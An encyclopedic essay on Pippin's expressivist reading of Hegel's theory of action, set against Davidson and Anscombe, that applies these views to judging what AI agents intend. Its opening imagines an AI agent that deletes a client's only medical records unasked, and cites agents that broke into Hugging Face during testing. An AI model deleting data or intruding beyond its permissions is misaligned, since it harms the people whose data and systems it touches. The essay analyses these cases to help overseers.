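# Expressivist agency: Pippin's reading of Hegel and the attribution of intentions to AI systems

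## Intentions, deeds and why AI systems raise the question

In philosophy, the expressivist account of action holds that a deed expresses an intention and gives it definite content. A more familiar picture treats the intention as a separate inner cause and the deed as its effect. The American philosopher Robert Pippin finds the expressivist view in the work of G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831). On his reading, how other people understand a deed also helps settle what the agent intended. The view bears on AI because people have begun to ask what an AI system intended when something goes wrong, as they have long asked about one another.

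Suppose a company sets an AI agent to cut its data storage bill. Overnight the agent deletes several thousand files, including the only copies of a client's medical records. Nobody told it to delete records. Investigators want to know what the system was trying to do and who is responsible for the loss: the employee who wrote the instruction, the company, the system's developer, or conceivably the system itself. Perhaps the system was clearing out duplicates and misclassified these files. Perhaps it was deleting whatever would lower the bill, whether or not anyone needed the files. The client loses the same records either way, but a system with the second aim is far more likely to do it again. Investigators faced both questions in a real case in the summer of 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

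Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a language model with tools attached. The model is a program that developers train on a great deal of text until it can continue a new text in a useful way. If it can run commands and open files, and the result of each step is fed back to it, it can work at a task for hours without supervision. Philosophers use "agent" for someone who acts and can have reasons for acting. It is an open question whether AI agents are agents in that sense.

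Many of these models write out some working before they answer or take a step. People often read this text, called the *chain of thought*, as evidence of the system's reasons. In the storage case, the model might write that the files look like old duplicates. If a human colleague wrote that, she would be reporting what she had in mind. It is less clear whether the model is doing the same, since the text can help it reach good answers without accurately describing what led to the deletion.

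*Oversight* is the work of finding out what an AI system is doing or is disposed to do, and correcting it. Overseers can usually learn what happened from the record of commands, but they mostly don't know the system's dispositions, meaning what it would do in circumstances that may never arise. For example, they may not know whether it would have deleted the records if the directory had been labeled "only copy". Someone who knows what a person intends can often answer such questions, so overseers care about intentions even when they aren't interested in blame. But philosophers disagree about what an intention is, and therefore about where an investigator should look for one.

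### The causal theory

The usual starting point is the causal theory of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. Donald Davidson gave the first explicit statement of it in a paper of 1963, as *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013) recounts. Roughly, an intentional action is a movement of the agent's body that the agent's reason causes. The reason consists of a "pro-attitude", such as a desire, together with a belief. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, puts the claim as a conditional. If a person A does φ intentionally, then for some property F:

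1. A has a pro-attitude towards actions that are F;
2. A believes that doing φ is an action that is F;
3. this attitude and this belief cause A to do φ.

The third clause matters most. Suppose a man called Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. Davidson argued that a person can have a reason and do what it recommends, yet not do it *because* of that reason. Something has to distinguish the reason that explains the trip from the one that merely fits it, and he saw no candidate except causation. Similarly, in the storage case, clearing duplicates and lowering the bill would each make sense of the deletion, and a causal theorist would tell the investigators to find out which of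 them produced it.

In Davidson's best-known example, which Pippin also uses, a man comes home, flips a switch and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. On Davidson's view, this is one action with several descriptions. It is intentional as flipping the switch and as turning on the light, because the man wanted the light on and believed the switch would do it. Alerting the burglar is also something he did, but not intentionally, because he had no idea he was doing it. Each further effect of an action allows a new description of it, but for Davidson the action itself is only the movement of the man's finger: "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

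Some philosophers of the time thought that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause and its effect must be independent of each other. But he thought an intention to signal a turn and the act of signalling are logically connected, because nothing would count as intentionally signalling without the intention. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are two things. An expressivist therefore cannot show that intentions do not cause deeds merely by showing that the two belong together by definition.

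The causal theory also has a difficulty, which Davidson himself pointed out. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he has not let go intentionally. The causes must therefore work "in the right way", and philosophers disagree about what that requires. Some require that the desire go on guiding the movement while it happens. Others require that the movement would have adjusted to new information, or that events followed the agent's plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution. The same problem would arise if an engineer found an internal state of the storage agent that favoured deleting the records and led to their deletion. She would still have to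 show that the agent was acting on that state when it deleted the records, and that the state did not merely cause the deletion as the climber's desire caused his grip to loosen.

Later versions of the theory add an intermediate step, in which the desire and the belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement. The expressivist account most directly opposes this version, because it treats the intention as complete before the deed and separate from it.

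### Anscombe's question "why?"

The main rival to Davidson's theory was the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's, in *Intention* (1957). She came to the subject through a public dispute in 1956, when she opposed Oxford's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, whom she considered a murderer for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One defence of Truman was that he had only signed a piece of paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* connects her later theory with that defence, and with her contempt for the "direction of intention", the idea that a bomber can make civilian deaths accidental by telling himself that he is aiming at something else.

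Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Her central example is a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why repeatedly, he answers that he is working a pump, then that he is pumping water into a house, and then that he is poisoning the people who live there, because the water is contaminated and he wants them dead. Each answer redescribes what he is doing and gives the intention behind the previous description. The question does not apply when someone can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that". An action is therefore intentional *under a description*, a point that Davidson took over from her. The man at the light switch did not know he was alerting the burglar, so his action was not intentional under that description.

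Davidson and Anscombe disagree about what makes such a description true. For Davidson, it is the action's causal history. Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional means mentioning an extra feature it has at the time, and she thought it a mistake to identify the "real" intention with something that sets the movements off. On her view, the intention lies in the order of means and ends that answers to the question "Why?" bring out. Much of that order is observable, so describing what a man is doing is often a correct answer to the question of what he intends.

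This raises a question about *avowals*, an agent's own statements of what it intends or intended. Anscombe imagined that the man at the pump knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. If we take him at his word, poisoning was not something he was doing for a reason. She then asked whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so. Her objection to the devout bomber shows why she could not simply answer yes. If killing the civilians is his means of ending the war, he intends to kill them, whatever he tells himself. A similar check applies to the storage agent. If it had deleted files in order of size, without ever comparing two of them, it would be hard to describe it as clearing out duplicates, whatever its chain of thought contained.

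Another of her examples is a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows, writing down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, whereas if it doesn't match the shopper's own list, the mistake is in what the shopper did. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, notes that philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". The distinction makes the doubt about the chain of thought more precise. The line about old duplicates would read the same whether it steered the deletions like the shopper's list, recorded them (perhaps wrongly) like the detective's, or was only a plausible sentence with little connection to the files.

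Anscombe also claimed that agents know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. I need to look at the board to learn what you are writing, but not to learn what I am writing. Davidson offered the counterexample of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. The man may not believe he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making the copies intentionally. Philosophers still dispute the example. The dispute matters here because an agent who always knew his own action in this way would seem to have little to learn about it from others.

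Davidson's challenge about Larry remains a problem for anyone who explains action without inner causes. If the haircut and the soda both make sense of Larry's trip, the pattern of reasons alone does not settle which one he went for. Some opponents of the causal theory answer by asking what the agent would have done had things been different. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy, but would still have eaten it had it been bland, then she ate it for her health. Overseers of a computer system can sometimes run this test directly, by giving the storage agent the same task again with the only copies clearly marked.

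### Hegel, Taylor and Pippin

Hegel discusses action mainly in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) and the *Philosophy of Right* (1820). He distinguishes the *deed* (*Tat*), everything an agent publicly brings about, from the *action* (*Handlung*), the part of the deed that others can ascribe to the agent because of what the agent knew and meant. Alerting the burglar is part of the man's deed but not part of his action in Hegel's narrower sense, although Davidson would call it a further description of the one action he performed.

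The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor brought Hegel into the argument about causes. In *Hegel's philosophy of mind*, Taylor (1983) proposed reading everything Hegel wrote about mind through Hegel's philosophy of action, on the ground that Hegel understood mind, or spirit (*Geist*), as entirely activity. Taylor contrasted the causal view with a "qualitative" one, on which actions differ from other events in kind, not merely in their cause. According to a review of the collection *Hegel on Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Taylor took Hegel to hold the qualitative view and criticize the causal one.

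Taylor's reading is called expressivist because it holds that a deed *expresses* the agent's purpose. A poet may have a fair idea of what she wants to write, but she could not have stated it in full beforehand, and she and everyone else find out what it was from the finished poem. Philosophers also use "expressivism" for an unrelated theory of moral language, which holds that a sentence like "stealing is wrong" voices an attitude rather than stating a fact.

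Pippin's main statement of his reading is *Hegel's Practical Philosophy* (2008), where he attributes to Hegel a "social theory of agency", on which being an agent at all requires engaging with other people in the right way and being recognized by them. He begins the chapter that develops the theory, *The freedom of the will*, by admitting that it seems odd to think other people have anything to do with whether I am acting. He also warns there that the noun "intention" can mislead when philosophers speak of acting *from* or *because of* an intention. Like Taylor, he refuses to treat an intention as a separate item that produces the deed.

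Pippin disagrees with Taylor about what spirit is. *Libertad y "sujeto absoluto" en Hegel*, which compares the two philosophers, identifies "embodied Spirit" as the key idea in Taylor's books of the 1970s, and Taylor's account of action includes the relation of individuals and communities to the divine. According to Brownlee's review of *Hegel's Practical Philosophy*, Pippin denies that spirit is a "Divine Mind or Cosmic spirit" with human beings as its vehicles. For Pippin, spirit is an achievement of people who hold one another to norms, and actions differ from other events because we may properly demand reasons for them from those we hold responsible. Expression therefore becomes a matter of giving and accepting reasons within shared institutions.

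Testa (2020), in *Expressive Embodiment*, objects to that change, arguing that Pippin and other "normative" readers neglect the body and habit, which Taylor's version had kept. The objection has some force for human beings, who do much of their skilled activity by habit, without thinking of reasons. It also affects whether the account could apply beyond humans. The storage agent cannot qualify under a theory that ties agency to a living body, but its status is at least open to argument if agency depends on the exchange of reasons.

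Brownlee also questions how much of this is Hegel's own view, finding too little evidence in the *Philosophy of Right* that recognition between persons plays the central role Pippin gives it. Brownlee thinks Pippin's book succeeds better as a reconstruction than as an interpretation. Whose theory it is hardly matters to the investigators of the deleted files. Pippin claims, with several qualifications, that the deed and its reception help to settle what an agent intended, and that claim has to be judged on the arguments he gives for it.

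## How a deed settles what was intended

Suppose Anna tells a friend that she will help him move house on Saturday. Pippin, following Anscombe, holds that she is making a pledge. She is not, as many people would say, reporting something in her mind, a decision that will later get her out of bed. Whether a pledge is spoken or made silently to oneself, he argues, its content and credibility stay open, even for the person making it, until she starts to carry it out. Anna may never have asked herself whether she meant an hour with the boxes or the whole day. She may also be less committed than she sounds, without lying to anyone.

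### From the pledge to the finished deed

Anna's actions on Saturday give the pledge its definite content. Pippin compares an intention to an artist's somewhat provisional plan, and denies that it moves the body as a foot moves a ball. In his main example, a poet has written a bad poem, "not a bad expression of a good poem". He argues that the poem on the page expresses her plan perfectly, because it shows what the plan amounted to. The poet will be tempted to say that she had a good poem in mind and couldn't find the words for it, but Pippin thinks that anyone who wants a better poem is asking for a different one.

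Pippin treats failures of resolve in the same way. Someone sets out to do one thing, finds it hard and does something easier. On the account Pippin finds in Hegel, they discover that they had never resolved to do the hard thing as firmly as they assumed, and had intended to keep going only until it became too difficult. Most people would say instead that they intended the hard thing and were too weak to see it through. Pippin accepts the consequence that there is no weakness of will, only ignorance, self-deceit and self-discovery.

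What someone has done depends partly on what other people count such conduct as. Pippin imagines a person who raises her hand in a meeting because she wants to speak, in a society where a raised hand means that one is communing with one's ancestors and wishes to be left alone. She has not signalled anything, so she has not carried out her intention to signal. More generally, Pippin holds that an agent successfully carries out an intention only if others attribute to her the same deed and intention that she attributes to herself.

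He also thinks that the agent's circumstances limit what she can intend. Nobody can intend to float three feet in the air and then blame gravity for the failure. A woman may sincerely believe she is acting on an intention to become Napoleon, but nothing she could do would realise it, so for Pippin she has only a fantasy of intending it. This seems too strict for people who don't know that their project is impossible. For centuries, mathematicians tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a ruler and compass, and nobody proved the task impossible until 1882. It would be strange to say that none of them had intended to do it. Another of Pippin's examples is easier to accept, because the agent's own knowledge sets the limit. Someone who draws a wobbly circle on a blackboard cannot claim to have intended a perfect one, since with even a minimal knowledge of how physical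 things behave he could only have intended the best circle he could draw.

Finally, the agent can look back at her deed and recognise it as hers, standing behind it with reasons she can offer to others, or she can find herself unable to. Pippin thinks we learn more about agency from this recovery of the deed than from any power to cause movements. He illustrates the idea with the film *On the Waterfront*, in which Marlon Brando plays a boxer who took a fall for money at his brother's urging and complains that he could have been a contender. Pippin suggests that a Hegelian brother might answer that the boxer has become openly what he already was implicitly, a man who wasted his talent. The boxer may be sad about that, but on this view his sadness doesn't presuppose that he could have acted otherwise. Pippin adds that a brother who talked like this would probably be trying to excuse his own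 part in the affair.

Yeomans (2009), reviewing *Hegel's Practical Philosophy* in *Ethics*, doubts that looking back is enough. A novelist rereads her early chapters and writes the next one differently because of what she found. A musician might leave a random note generator running and pick out the sequences he likes, with no effect on the notes that follow. Both interpret their material, but only the novelist controls what she is making. Yeomans thinks Pippin cannot distinguish the two once he removes causes from his account. Pippin does describe agents who respond to obstacles while they act and stay sensitive to how others will understand them, which makes them more like the novelist. But it is hard to see what responding to an obstacle could be if nothing in the agent affects what she does next. This is a serious objection to his claim that intentions do not cause deeds. It is weaker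 against his claim about the content of intentions, since an unfinished plan could still have effects.

### Three readings of the thesis

Pippin describes his main point as both epistemological and metaphysical, meaning that it concerns what we can know about intentions as well as what they are. He also makes a claim about success. It helps to separate the three:

- On the *knowledge reading*, the deed reveals what the agent intended, sometimes even to the agent.
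- On the *content reading*, there is no complete fact about what the agent intended until she has acted and others have responded. The deed and its *uptake*, meaning how other people interpret it, describe it and respond to it, fix the content.
- On the *success reading*, uptake decides whether the agent carried out her intention, whatever its content was.

Suppose Anna turns up on Saturday, carries boxes for an hour and leaves. On the knowledge reading, she may only ever have been willing to give an hour, and she and her friend have now found this out. On the content reading, her intention was not definite beforehand. Her leaving, together with her friend's taking the hour as help or as a token gesture, settles what she had intended. On the success reading, she intended to help, but it remains open whether carrying boxes for an hour counts as helping someone move.

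All three readings appear in Pippin's chapter. He writes that even the agent can determine only in retrospect what she must have intended. He takes Hegel to reject "any *ex ante* determinate content" for intentions, meaning content that is definite beforehand. The success reading is his condition that others attribute the same deed and intention.

Only the content reading clearly separates Pippin from the causal theory. Knowles (2011), who defends causal explanations of action in a review of the book for the *Philosophical Quarterly*, points out that Davidson also thought people could be mistaken about what they were doing. A causal theorist could also readily agree that a signal has failed if nobody understands it. So the important question is how much of Pippin's evidence from Hegel supports the content reading.

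### The passages in Hegel

The main passages are five sections of the *Phenomenology of Spirit* and two of the *Encyclopaedia Logic*. Several concern knowledge. In §401 of the *Phenomenology*, as Pippin quotes it, Hegel writes that an individual "cannot know what he is" before making himself a reality through action. In §469, self-consciousness learns from its deed "the developed nature of what it actually did". Neither sentence implies that there was nothing to know beforehand. §469 is also about what the agent did, which may be very different from what he intended. Oedipus learned that he had killed his father, but Pippin himself notes that Hegel objected to attributing the murder to Oedipus.

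§112 of the *Encyclopaedia Logic* concerns people who say that a person's essence matters and his conduct does not. Hegel partly agrees, because we should understand what people do as the manifestation of something inward. But he argues that what is inward proves itself only by appearing, and that people often appeal to their inner selves to escape judgement. The word "proves" suggests the knowledge reading, since people can usually prove only what was already so. The passage also supports Pippin's refusal to treat agents as the final authority on themselves.

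The best evidence for the content reading is §322 of the *Phenomenology*, where Hegel attacks physiognomy, the supposed science of reading character from faces. He borrows a joke from Georg Christoph Lichtenberg in which one man tells another that he acts honestly, but that his face shows he is a rogue forcing himself to do so. Lichtenberg recommends answering with a box on the ear. Hegel agrees and adds, in J. B. Baillie's translation, *The Phenomenology of Mind*, that a man's true being is his act. What a person merely means is "endlessly determined and determinable", because one can always refine it further. The completed act is murder, theft or a deed of bravery, and people can say which of these it is.

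This comes close to what Pippin needs, because the deed settles something that was open before it. But in this passage Hegel is asking whether a person's reality lies in his deed, in his face, or in what he privately takes himself to be. Someone could agree that a thief is a thief whatever he tells himself, and still think that he had a definite plan before he stole anything.

In §140 of the *Encyclopaedia Logic*, Hegel makes the more general claim that "what is only something inner, is also thereby only external". Applied to action, this principle counts against the idea that an intention can be complete in itself without being expressed in anything the agent does. But it does not specify when an intention becomes definite, so it supports the content reading only in combination with Pippin's own arguments.

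The two remaining passages concern other people. In §417 of the *Phenomenology* Hegel discusses agents who pride themselves on their integrity and don't care what anyone thinks. They see others who take an interest in their work as flies hurrying to freshly poured milk. Hegel answers that by acting they have put something on display, which makes it everyone's business. His answer denies the agent sole authority over what she has *done*, but leaves open whether she has sole authority over what she intended.

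Pippin emphasises §640, which he treats as Hegel's reminder of a result Hegel had already established. Baillie's version in *The Phenomenology of Mind* reads: "this very fact, that the content is recognized, makes the deed an actuality". This is good evidence for the success reading, but it fits the content reading badly. In the same sentence Hegel describes acting as the "translation" of an individual content into a medium in which others recognise it, and translation requires a content that already exists. The context is also a reason for caution, because Hegel is describing people who rely on conscience and trust that others will recognise whatever they do out of conviction. In §644 he observes that others may see fraud where such a person sees himself providing for his family.

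One passage outside Pippin's main group suggests that uptake does not fix the whole content of an action. In §312, also in *The Phenomenology of Mind*, Hegel writes that speech and action express the inner both too much and too little. They express too little because, once out in the world, they can become something other than what they were "in and for themselves" as a particular individual's actions. If uptake fixed all of their content, other people would have nothing to distort. The passage shows that Hegel had noticed this problem, but it is not decisive, because he is explaining why people look for a better expression of the inner and end up studying faces.

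Knowles thinks the *Philosophy of Right* settles the matter against Pippin. In §120 Hegel says agents have a right that the general character of their action should have been "present all along" in their will. Knowles comments that this doesn't sound like someone who believes intentions emerge only when actions are complete.

### What an avowal can settle

Pippin reconciles the two books by separating two questions. The first is how much weight an agent's own view of what she was doing should have when others judge what she did and how responsible she is for it. The second is how anyone can determine what that view was. He argues that Hegel gives the agent's view a great deal of weight in the *Philosophy of Right*, but that nothing in the book commits Hegel to accepting whatever the agent says her view was.

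Courts draw a similar distinction. To convict someone of theft, a court may have to establish that he meant to keep what he took. The verdict can depend entirely on his intention, but his testimony about it is only evidence, which the court can reject. Pippin's own example is Kate Croy in Henry James's novel *The Wings of the Dove*. She tells herself that she and her boyfriend are helping a dying heiress to experience love, and that they never meant to hurt anyone. A reader who judges them needs to know what they intended, but Kate's account doesn't settle this, even if she believes it, because so much of what the couple do makes sense only as a way of getting the heiress's money.

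An agent's avowals have some authority, but Pippin thinks she is not always reliable, even if she may well be the best person to ask. She has authority about what she *takes* herself to have resolved, though she may still be wrong about what she has resolved. He quotes Anscombe's remark that a man has absolute authority in saying what he dreamt, but not in saying what he intends. Pippin knows of no method that will settle every conflict between an avowal and a deed, but he sensibly thinks the best evidence is usually what else the agent does. A single deed therefore often reveals rather little. A friend who stops helping after an hour may be half-hearted or may have a bad back, and her friends will learn more from what she does the next time someone asks for help.

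This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Hegel must choose between respecting an agent's point of view and allowing others to dispute her account of it, but it is a weaker answer to Knowles. His quotation from §120 is about timing, and an agent can have a definite intention from the start while being mistaken about what it is. Pippin replies to such readings that, throughout this part of the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel warns against determining the content of an intention apart from what the agent did in public. But someone who accepts only the knowledge reading would give the same warning.

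### Limits on the thesis

Pippin denies that anything comes into existence backwards in time, and he rejects Arto Laitinen's suggestion that his view might imply this. He holds that no mental episode appears after the deed and becomes the intention behind it, and that other people do not create the intention by describing it. In "the vast majority of cases", he adds, an intention that the agent had already formulated determinately simply unfolds in what she does, and others take her to be doing exactly that. Knowles offers himself as a counterexample, since he knows as he types that he is finishing his review. Pippin could reply that this is one of the many cases in which nothing goes wrong. He is interested in cases where an agent exaggerates her commitment or insists on a description of the deed that nobody else accepts.

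Accidents do not change what an agent intended. Pippin says that if I pitch a ball and a gust of wind drives it into your head, I have not killed you, although you died as a result of something I started. He does not even count your death as my deed. Likewise, someone who tries to help another person and unexpectedly does him great harm has not thereby revealed a wish to harm him. An agent may also not know what a gesture means to the people around her, or how much her plan would require of her. In such cases, Pippin writes, "you really did intend something that was not realized".

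Agents remain answerable for what they could reasonably foresee. A man who shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre cannot escape responsibility by saying that he only intended a joke. But Pippin limits which consequences count as part of the deed. The meaning of the bombing of Nagasaki will go on changing as later generations look back on it, but the scope of what Truman did is fixed by how he saw it, the relevant description at the time and what he could reasonably have foreseen. Similarly, if a novel changes American literature, writing the novel is something its author did, but changing American literature is not.

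People who live under repression are a harder case, because their public conduct may not show what they believe. Pippin accepts this as a reason to hold them less responsible. He also thinks such a person may never find out whether he is the hero he imagines himself to be. As the penalty for speaking out falls from prison to social discomfort, his silence becomes better evidence that his convictions are only wishes. Hypocrites can also hide what they think for a long time. Pippin insists only that a hidden attitude must show in some of what the person does. You can pretend to trust a man you distrust, but you will not willingly put your fate in his hands. Pippin observes that this is why people who suspect hypocrisy often devise tests to expose it.

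Given these limits, the raised hand no longer supports the strongest version of his thesis. If uptake fixed the content of an intention, the woman in the meeting would have intended to commune with her ancestors. Pippin expressly denies that she did this, since she didn't know what the gesture meant. She intended to signal and failed. We can describe her failure only because the content of her intention did not depend on how the others understood her.

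### What remains of the strong thesis

The strong thesis is that no intention has a definite content until the agent has acted and others have responded. Pippin seems inconsistent here, since he writes that most prior intentions are determinately formulated but also that Hegel rejects any determinate content beforehand. Perhaps he means that the words are definite but what they commit the speaker to is not. Anna's sentence "I'll help you move" is clear enough, although it leaves open how long she will stay and whether she will lift the piano. On this interpretation, intentions are indefinite in a familiar way, some much more so than others. But Anna settles most of what she left open herself on Saturday, by deciding when to go home, and her friend's reaction has little to do with it.

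Pippin's main reason for the stronger claim is that people are often wrong about what they intend. But a person can only be wrong if there is something to be wrong about. Suppose a man says that he intends to be polite to a colleague tomorrow, and is then rude. We know that he didn't live up to what he said because it had a definite content. His rudeness makes us doubt whether he had really resolved to be polite, but it gives us no reason to think that it was unclear what being polite would have involved.

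To support his view of such cases, Pippin compares them with Moore's paradox. It would be absurd for me to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it". He thinks it is impossible in the same sense to say "I intend to be polite to him today, but I know I won't be". He concludes that if I am not polite, and no accident prevented me, then I did not intend to be polite. The comparison doesn't establish this. It can be raining without my believing it, and other people can say so without absurdity. It is absurd only when I say it myself. Similarly, it could be true that I intend to be polite and will not be, even if I could never sensibly say so.

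He also mentions Hilary Putnam's and Tyler Burge's arguments that what a person thinks depends partly on things outside her head. In Burge's example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. What he believes depends on what "arthritis" means in his community, where doctors use the word only for a disease of the joints. If this is right, intentions are social too, since an intention to vote or to get married depends on institutions that the agent did not invent. But those institutions already exist when the agent forms her intention, so Burge's argument gives no reason to think that people who respond afterwards can change what she intended.

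Pippin relies on the content reading to answer another objection, that he confuses an intention with our best means of finding out about it, which might still give us a distorted picture. He replies that this worry arises only if there is a separate, already definite intention to find, and he thinks there is none. If his case for that is incomplete, the worry comes back. The investigators of the deleted medical records might all agree about what the storage agent was trying to do and still be wrong.

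In some cases, however, other people's responses plausibly do help to fix what someone meant. In a footnote, Pippin discusses an observation by the philosopher Stanley Cavell. I try to say something and have no better way of putting it. Then someone else puts it differently, and only now can I answer, "Yes, that's what I meant". It would be a stretch to say that the other person's exact thought was in my mind all along, but it wasn't simply imposed on me either. Something similar can happen with deeds. A woman makes a remark at dinner that is half joke and half complaint, and she hasn't decided which. Her husband laughs, and she lets it be a joke. The content reading describes these cases well, but in each the intention was unfinished to begin with, and the speaker accepted what the other person made of it.

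## The case that intentions are formed before others respond

The woman at dinner hadn't decided whether her remark was a joke, so her husband's laugh could help decide it. People who deceive themselves are different, because they seem to have a definite intention that they don't admit to. Suppose Clara gives a toast at a party for Martin, a colleague who has just received the promotion she wanted. She believes she is being kind. She tells three funny stories about him, and in each one someone else rescues him from a mistake. The guests laugh uneasily. On the way home a friend tells Clara that she was mocking him, and she is indignant. A week later she finds her notes for the toast and sees that she had crossed out every story in which Martin did something well.

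On the content reading, there was no complete fact about what Clara intended until she had spoken and others had responded. Philosophers call this claim the *retrospective determination* of intention. Its critics accept that Clara learned something afterwards, but they think she learned about an intention she had already formed. This fits the natural description of the case, that Clara meant to mock Martin from the start and her friend noticed before she did.

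### Laitinen's four perspectives

People ask different questions about an action at different times, and some critics think that Pippin runs these questions together. Laitinen (2004), in *Hegel on Intersubjective and Retrospective Determination of Intention*, distinguishes four perspectives:

- the agent's perspective at the time, which includes how she understood what she was doing and the description under which she did it;
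- the agent's later perspective, from which she asks whether the action was justified and whether it expressed her true goals;
- the perspective of other people, who judge the action afterwards by the practices and customs of their society;
- the perspective of world history, in which Hegel thought that reason gradually emerges.

Julius Caesar shows why it helps to distinguish these. In his lectures on the philosophy of history, Hegel describes Caesar as fighting his rivals to protect his position, and as bringing about a change of government that Rome needed. Historians can recognise that change in what Caesar did without supposing he intended it.

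Laitinen holds that the intention operating in an action belongs to the agent's perspective at the time. The agent forms it herself, before or while she acts, as common sense assumes. He agrees with Taylor and Pippin that people often come to understand, justify and accept what they have done only in retrospect, but he denies that this later understanding determines what they intended. On Laitinen's reading, Hegel entertains the idea that intentions are determined retrospectively in the *Phenomenology* but does not endorse it. He takes the distinction between deed and action in the *Philosophy of Right* to show that Hegel's mature view was the common-sense one.

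Later reflection can still change how a person relates to what she did. Clara might come to care less about winning and say that the toast doesn't express who she is. Laitinen thinks a person can disown an act in this sense while admitting full responsibility for it. He contrasts this with disowning an act by claiming that she wasn't responding to reasons at all when she did it, and so was no more accountable than a small child. On his view, coming to see the act differently doesn't change what she originally intended.

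Clara's case is harder for Laitinen than it first appears. If her own description of the toast settles what she intended, then she intended to be kind, and her friend is mistaken. Laitinen avoids this result by accepting that agents don't always know their intentions. He quotes Dudley Knowles, who says he could learn from someone's criticism that he intended to spite another person, though he had "somehow concealed that from myself". Clara's intention can therefore belong to her perspective at the time even though she could not have reported it. This concession is sensible, but it means that an agent's understanding of what she is doing can differ from the intention she is acting on, although Laitinen assigns both to the same perspective.

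### What is left of the disagreement with Pippin

Pippin replies that he never meant that an intention is formed after the deed. If so, he and Laitinen are closer than their dispute suggests. Both think an agent may find out only afterwards what she intended. They can also agree that the agent doesn't have the last word on the result, since Laitinen notes that critics and audiences have as much say as the author in what the finished work actually is.

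Pippin and Laitinen still disagree about whether Hegel thinks intentions are definite beforehand. Pippin takes Hegel to deny it, and Laitinen thinks Hegel's mature view affirms it. But it is hard to find a case on which they must disagree. Pippin accepts that most intentions simply unfold in what people do. When someone has deceived herself, he says she discovers that she was never as resolved as she had assumed, and Laitinen could say the same. The remaining cases are half-formed intentions, like the one behind the remark at dinner, and there Laitinen could reply that the speaker did have an intention beforehand but hadn't finished forming it.

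Pippin's talk of discovery is harder to defend in the case of the bad poet. John McDowell, who shares much of Pippin's social view of agency, accuses him of abusing the concept of intention, in an objection quoted in *Brandom on Hegel and the Retrospective Determination of Intention* (Levine, 2022). McDowell agrees that there was never a good poem hidden in the poet's head, but he thinks the poet made the intention specific by writing, and "did not find out what it was all along". This seems right, because the poet had no plan for exactly these words before writing them. Clara, however, was already avoiding compliments when she edited her notes. Pippin describes both as learning what they had intended, which is true only of Clara.

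Katerina Deligiorgi tries to mediate between Pippin and McDowell. According to Veronica Ceruti's review of the collection *Hegel on Action*, Deligiorgi objects that retrospective determination conflicts with the forward-looking character of intentions. A person who intends to do something aims at what she has yet to do. Deligiorgi therefore keeps only a minimal claim about knowledge, that agents may have to look back to know what they intended. Laitinen's four perspectives give no reason to reject that claim.

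### Which reason moved her

Clara could have told those stories to show affection, as people often do when they tease a colleague at a party, or to cut Martin down. Either reason would make sense of the toast, just as either a haircut or a bottle of soda would make sense of Larry's trip to the barber.

Knowles thinks this is why people use causal language when they explain actions. We may truly ascribe many attitudes and beliefs to an agent, but "it was some determinate purpose which was motivating on the occasion", and that purpose explains what she did. He finds some support in the *Science of Logic*, where Hegel denies that we can explain human actions as we explain the motion of planets or billiard balls. But Hegel accepts that people speak of causes loosely or figuratively when they explain what they and others do. Knowles complains that Pippin overlooks this.

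The objection matters for responsibility. In §117 of the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel says that agents have a right to answer only for the aspects of a deed that they knew about and that were part of their purpose. Interpreters call this the *right of knowledge*. To respect it, we have to find out which purpose Clara was acting on, not just which purposes would have made the toast reasonable. Unless one of her two reasons moved her and the other didn't, nobody could say whether she should apologise for malice or only for bad judgement.

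Pippin holds that a reason can explain an action without causing it. He looks for the agent's real reason in the pattern of what she does, as he does with Kate Croy. That pattern counts against Clara, who crossed out all the flattering stories and kept only the embarrassing ones. Also, if she would have kept the flattering stories had someone else won the promotion, affection doesn't explain her choice.

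So Pippin can usually say which reason was operative. A causal theorist will reply that these facts about Clara hold because something in her was already guiding the selection when she edited her notes. I think Knowles can make this point even if Pippin is right that intentions do not push the body into motion. Ceruti reports that Knowles, in his essay in *Hegel on Action*, takes an effect to be nothing other than the manifestation of its cause, rather than relying on a purely physical notion of causation like Davidson's. This brings Knowles close to the expressivist view that a deed manifests an intention. But his argument still requires that the purpose was definite when the agent acted on it, and Pippin's strongest claim denies this.

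### Brandom and the unfolding norm

Robert Brandom defends retrospective determination in more detail than Pippin does. He begins with Davidson's idea that one event has many descriptions. In *Some Post-Davidsonian Elements of Hegel's Theory of Agency*, Brandom (2011) takes Hegel's "deed" and "action" to refer to the same event. The deed is the event under all its true descriptions, including those that later effects make available. It counts as an action because some of those descriptions gave the agent a reason to do it.

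Brandom also distinguishes an agent's purpose, which is what she decides to do, from her intention, which is broader. Levine gives the example of an arsonist whose purpose is to burn down a blue house. If one shop has run out of accelerant, he goes to another, which changes his plan but not his intention. Brandom therefore treats an intention as a norm, or standard, that guides the whole process of carrying out a purpose, not a mental state that causes that process. He also holds that its content includes everything in the finished deed, even consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

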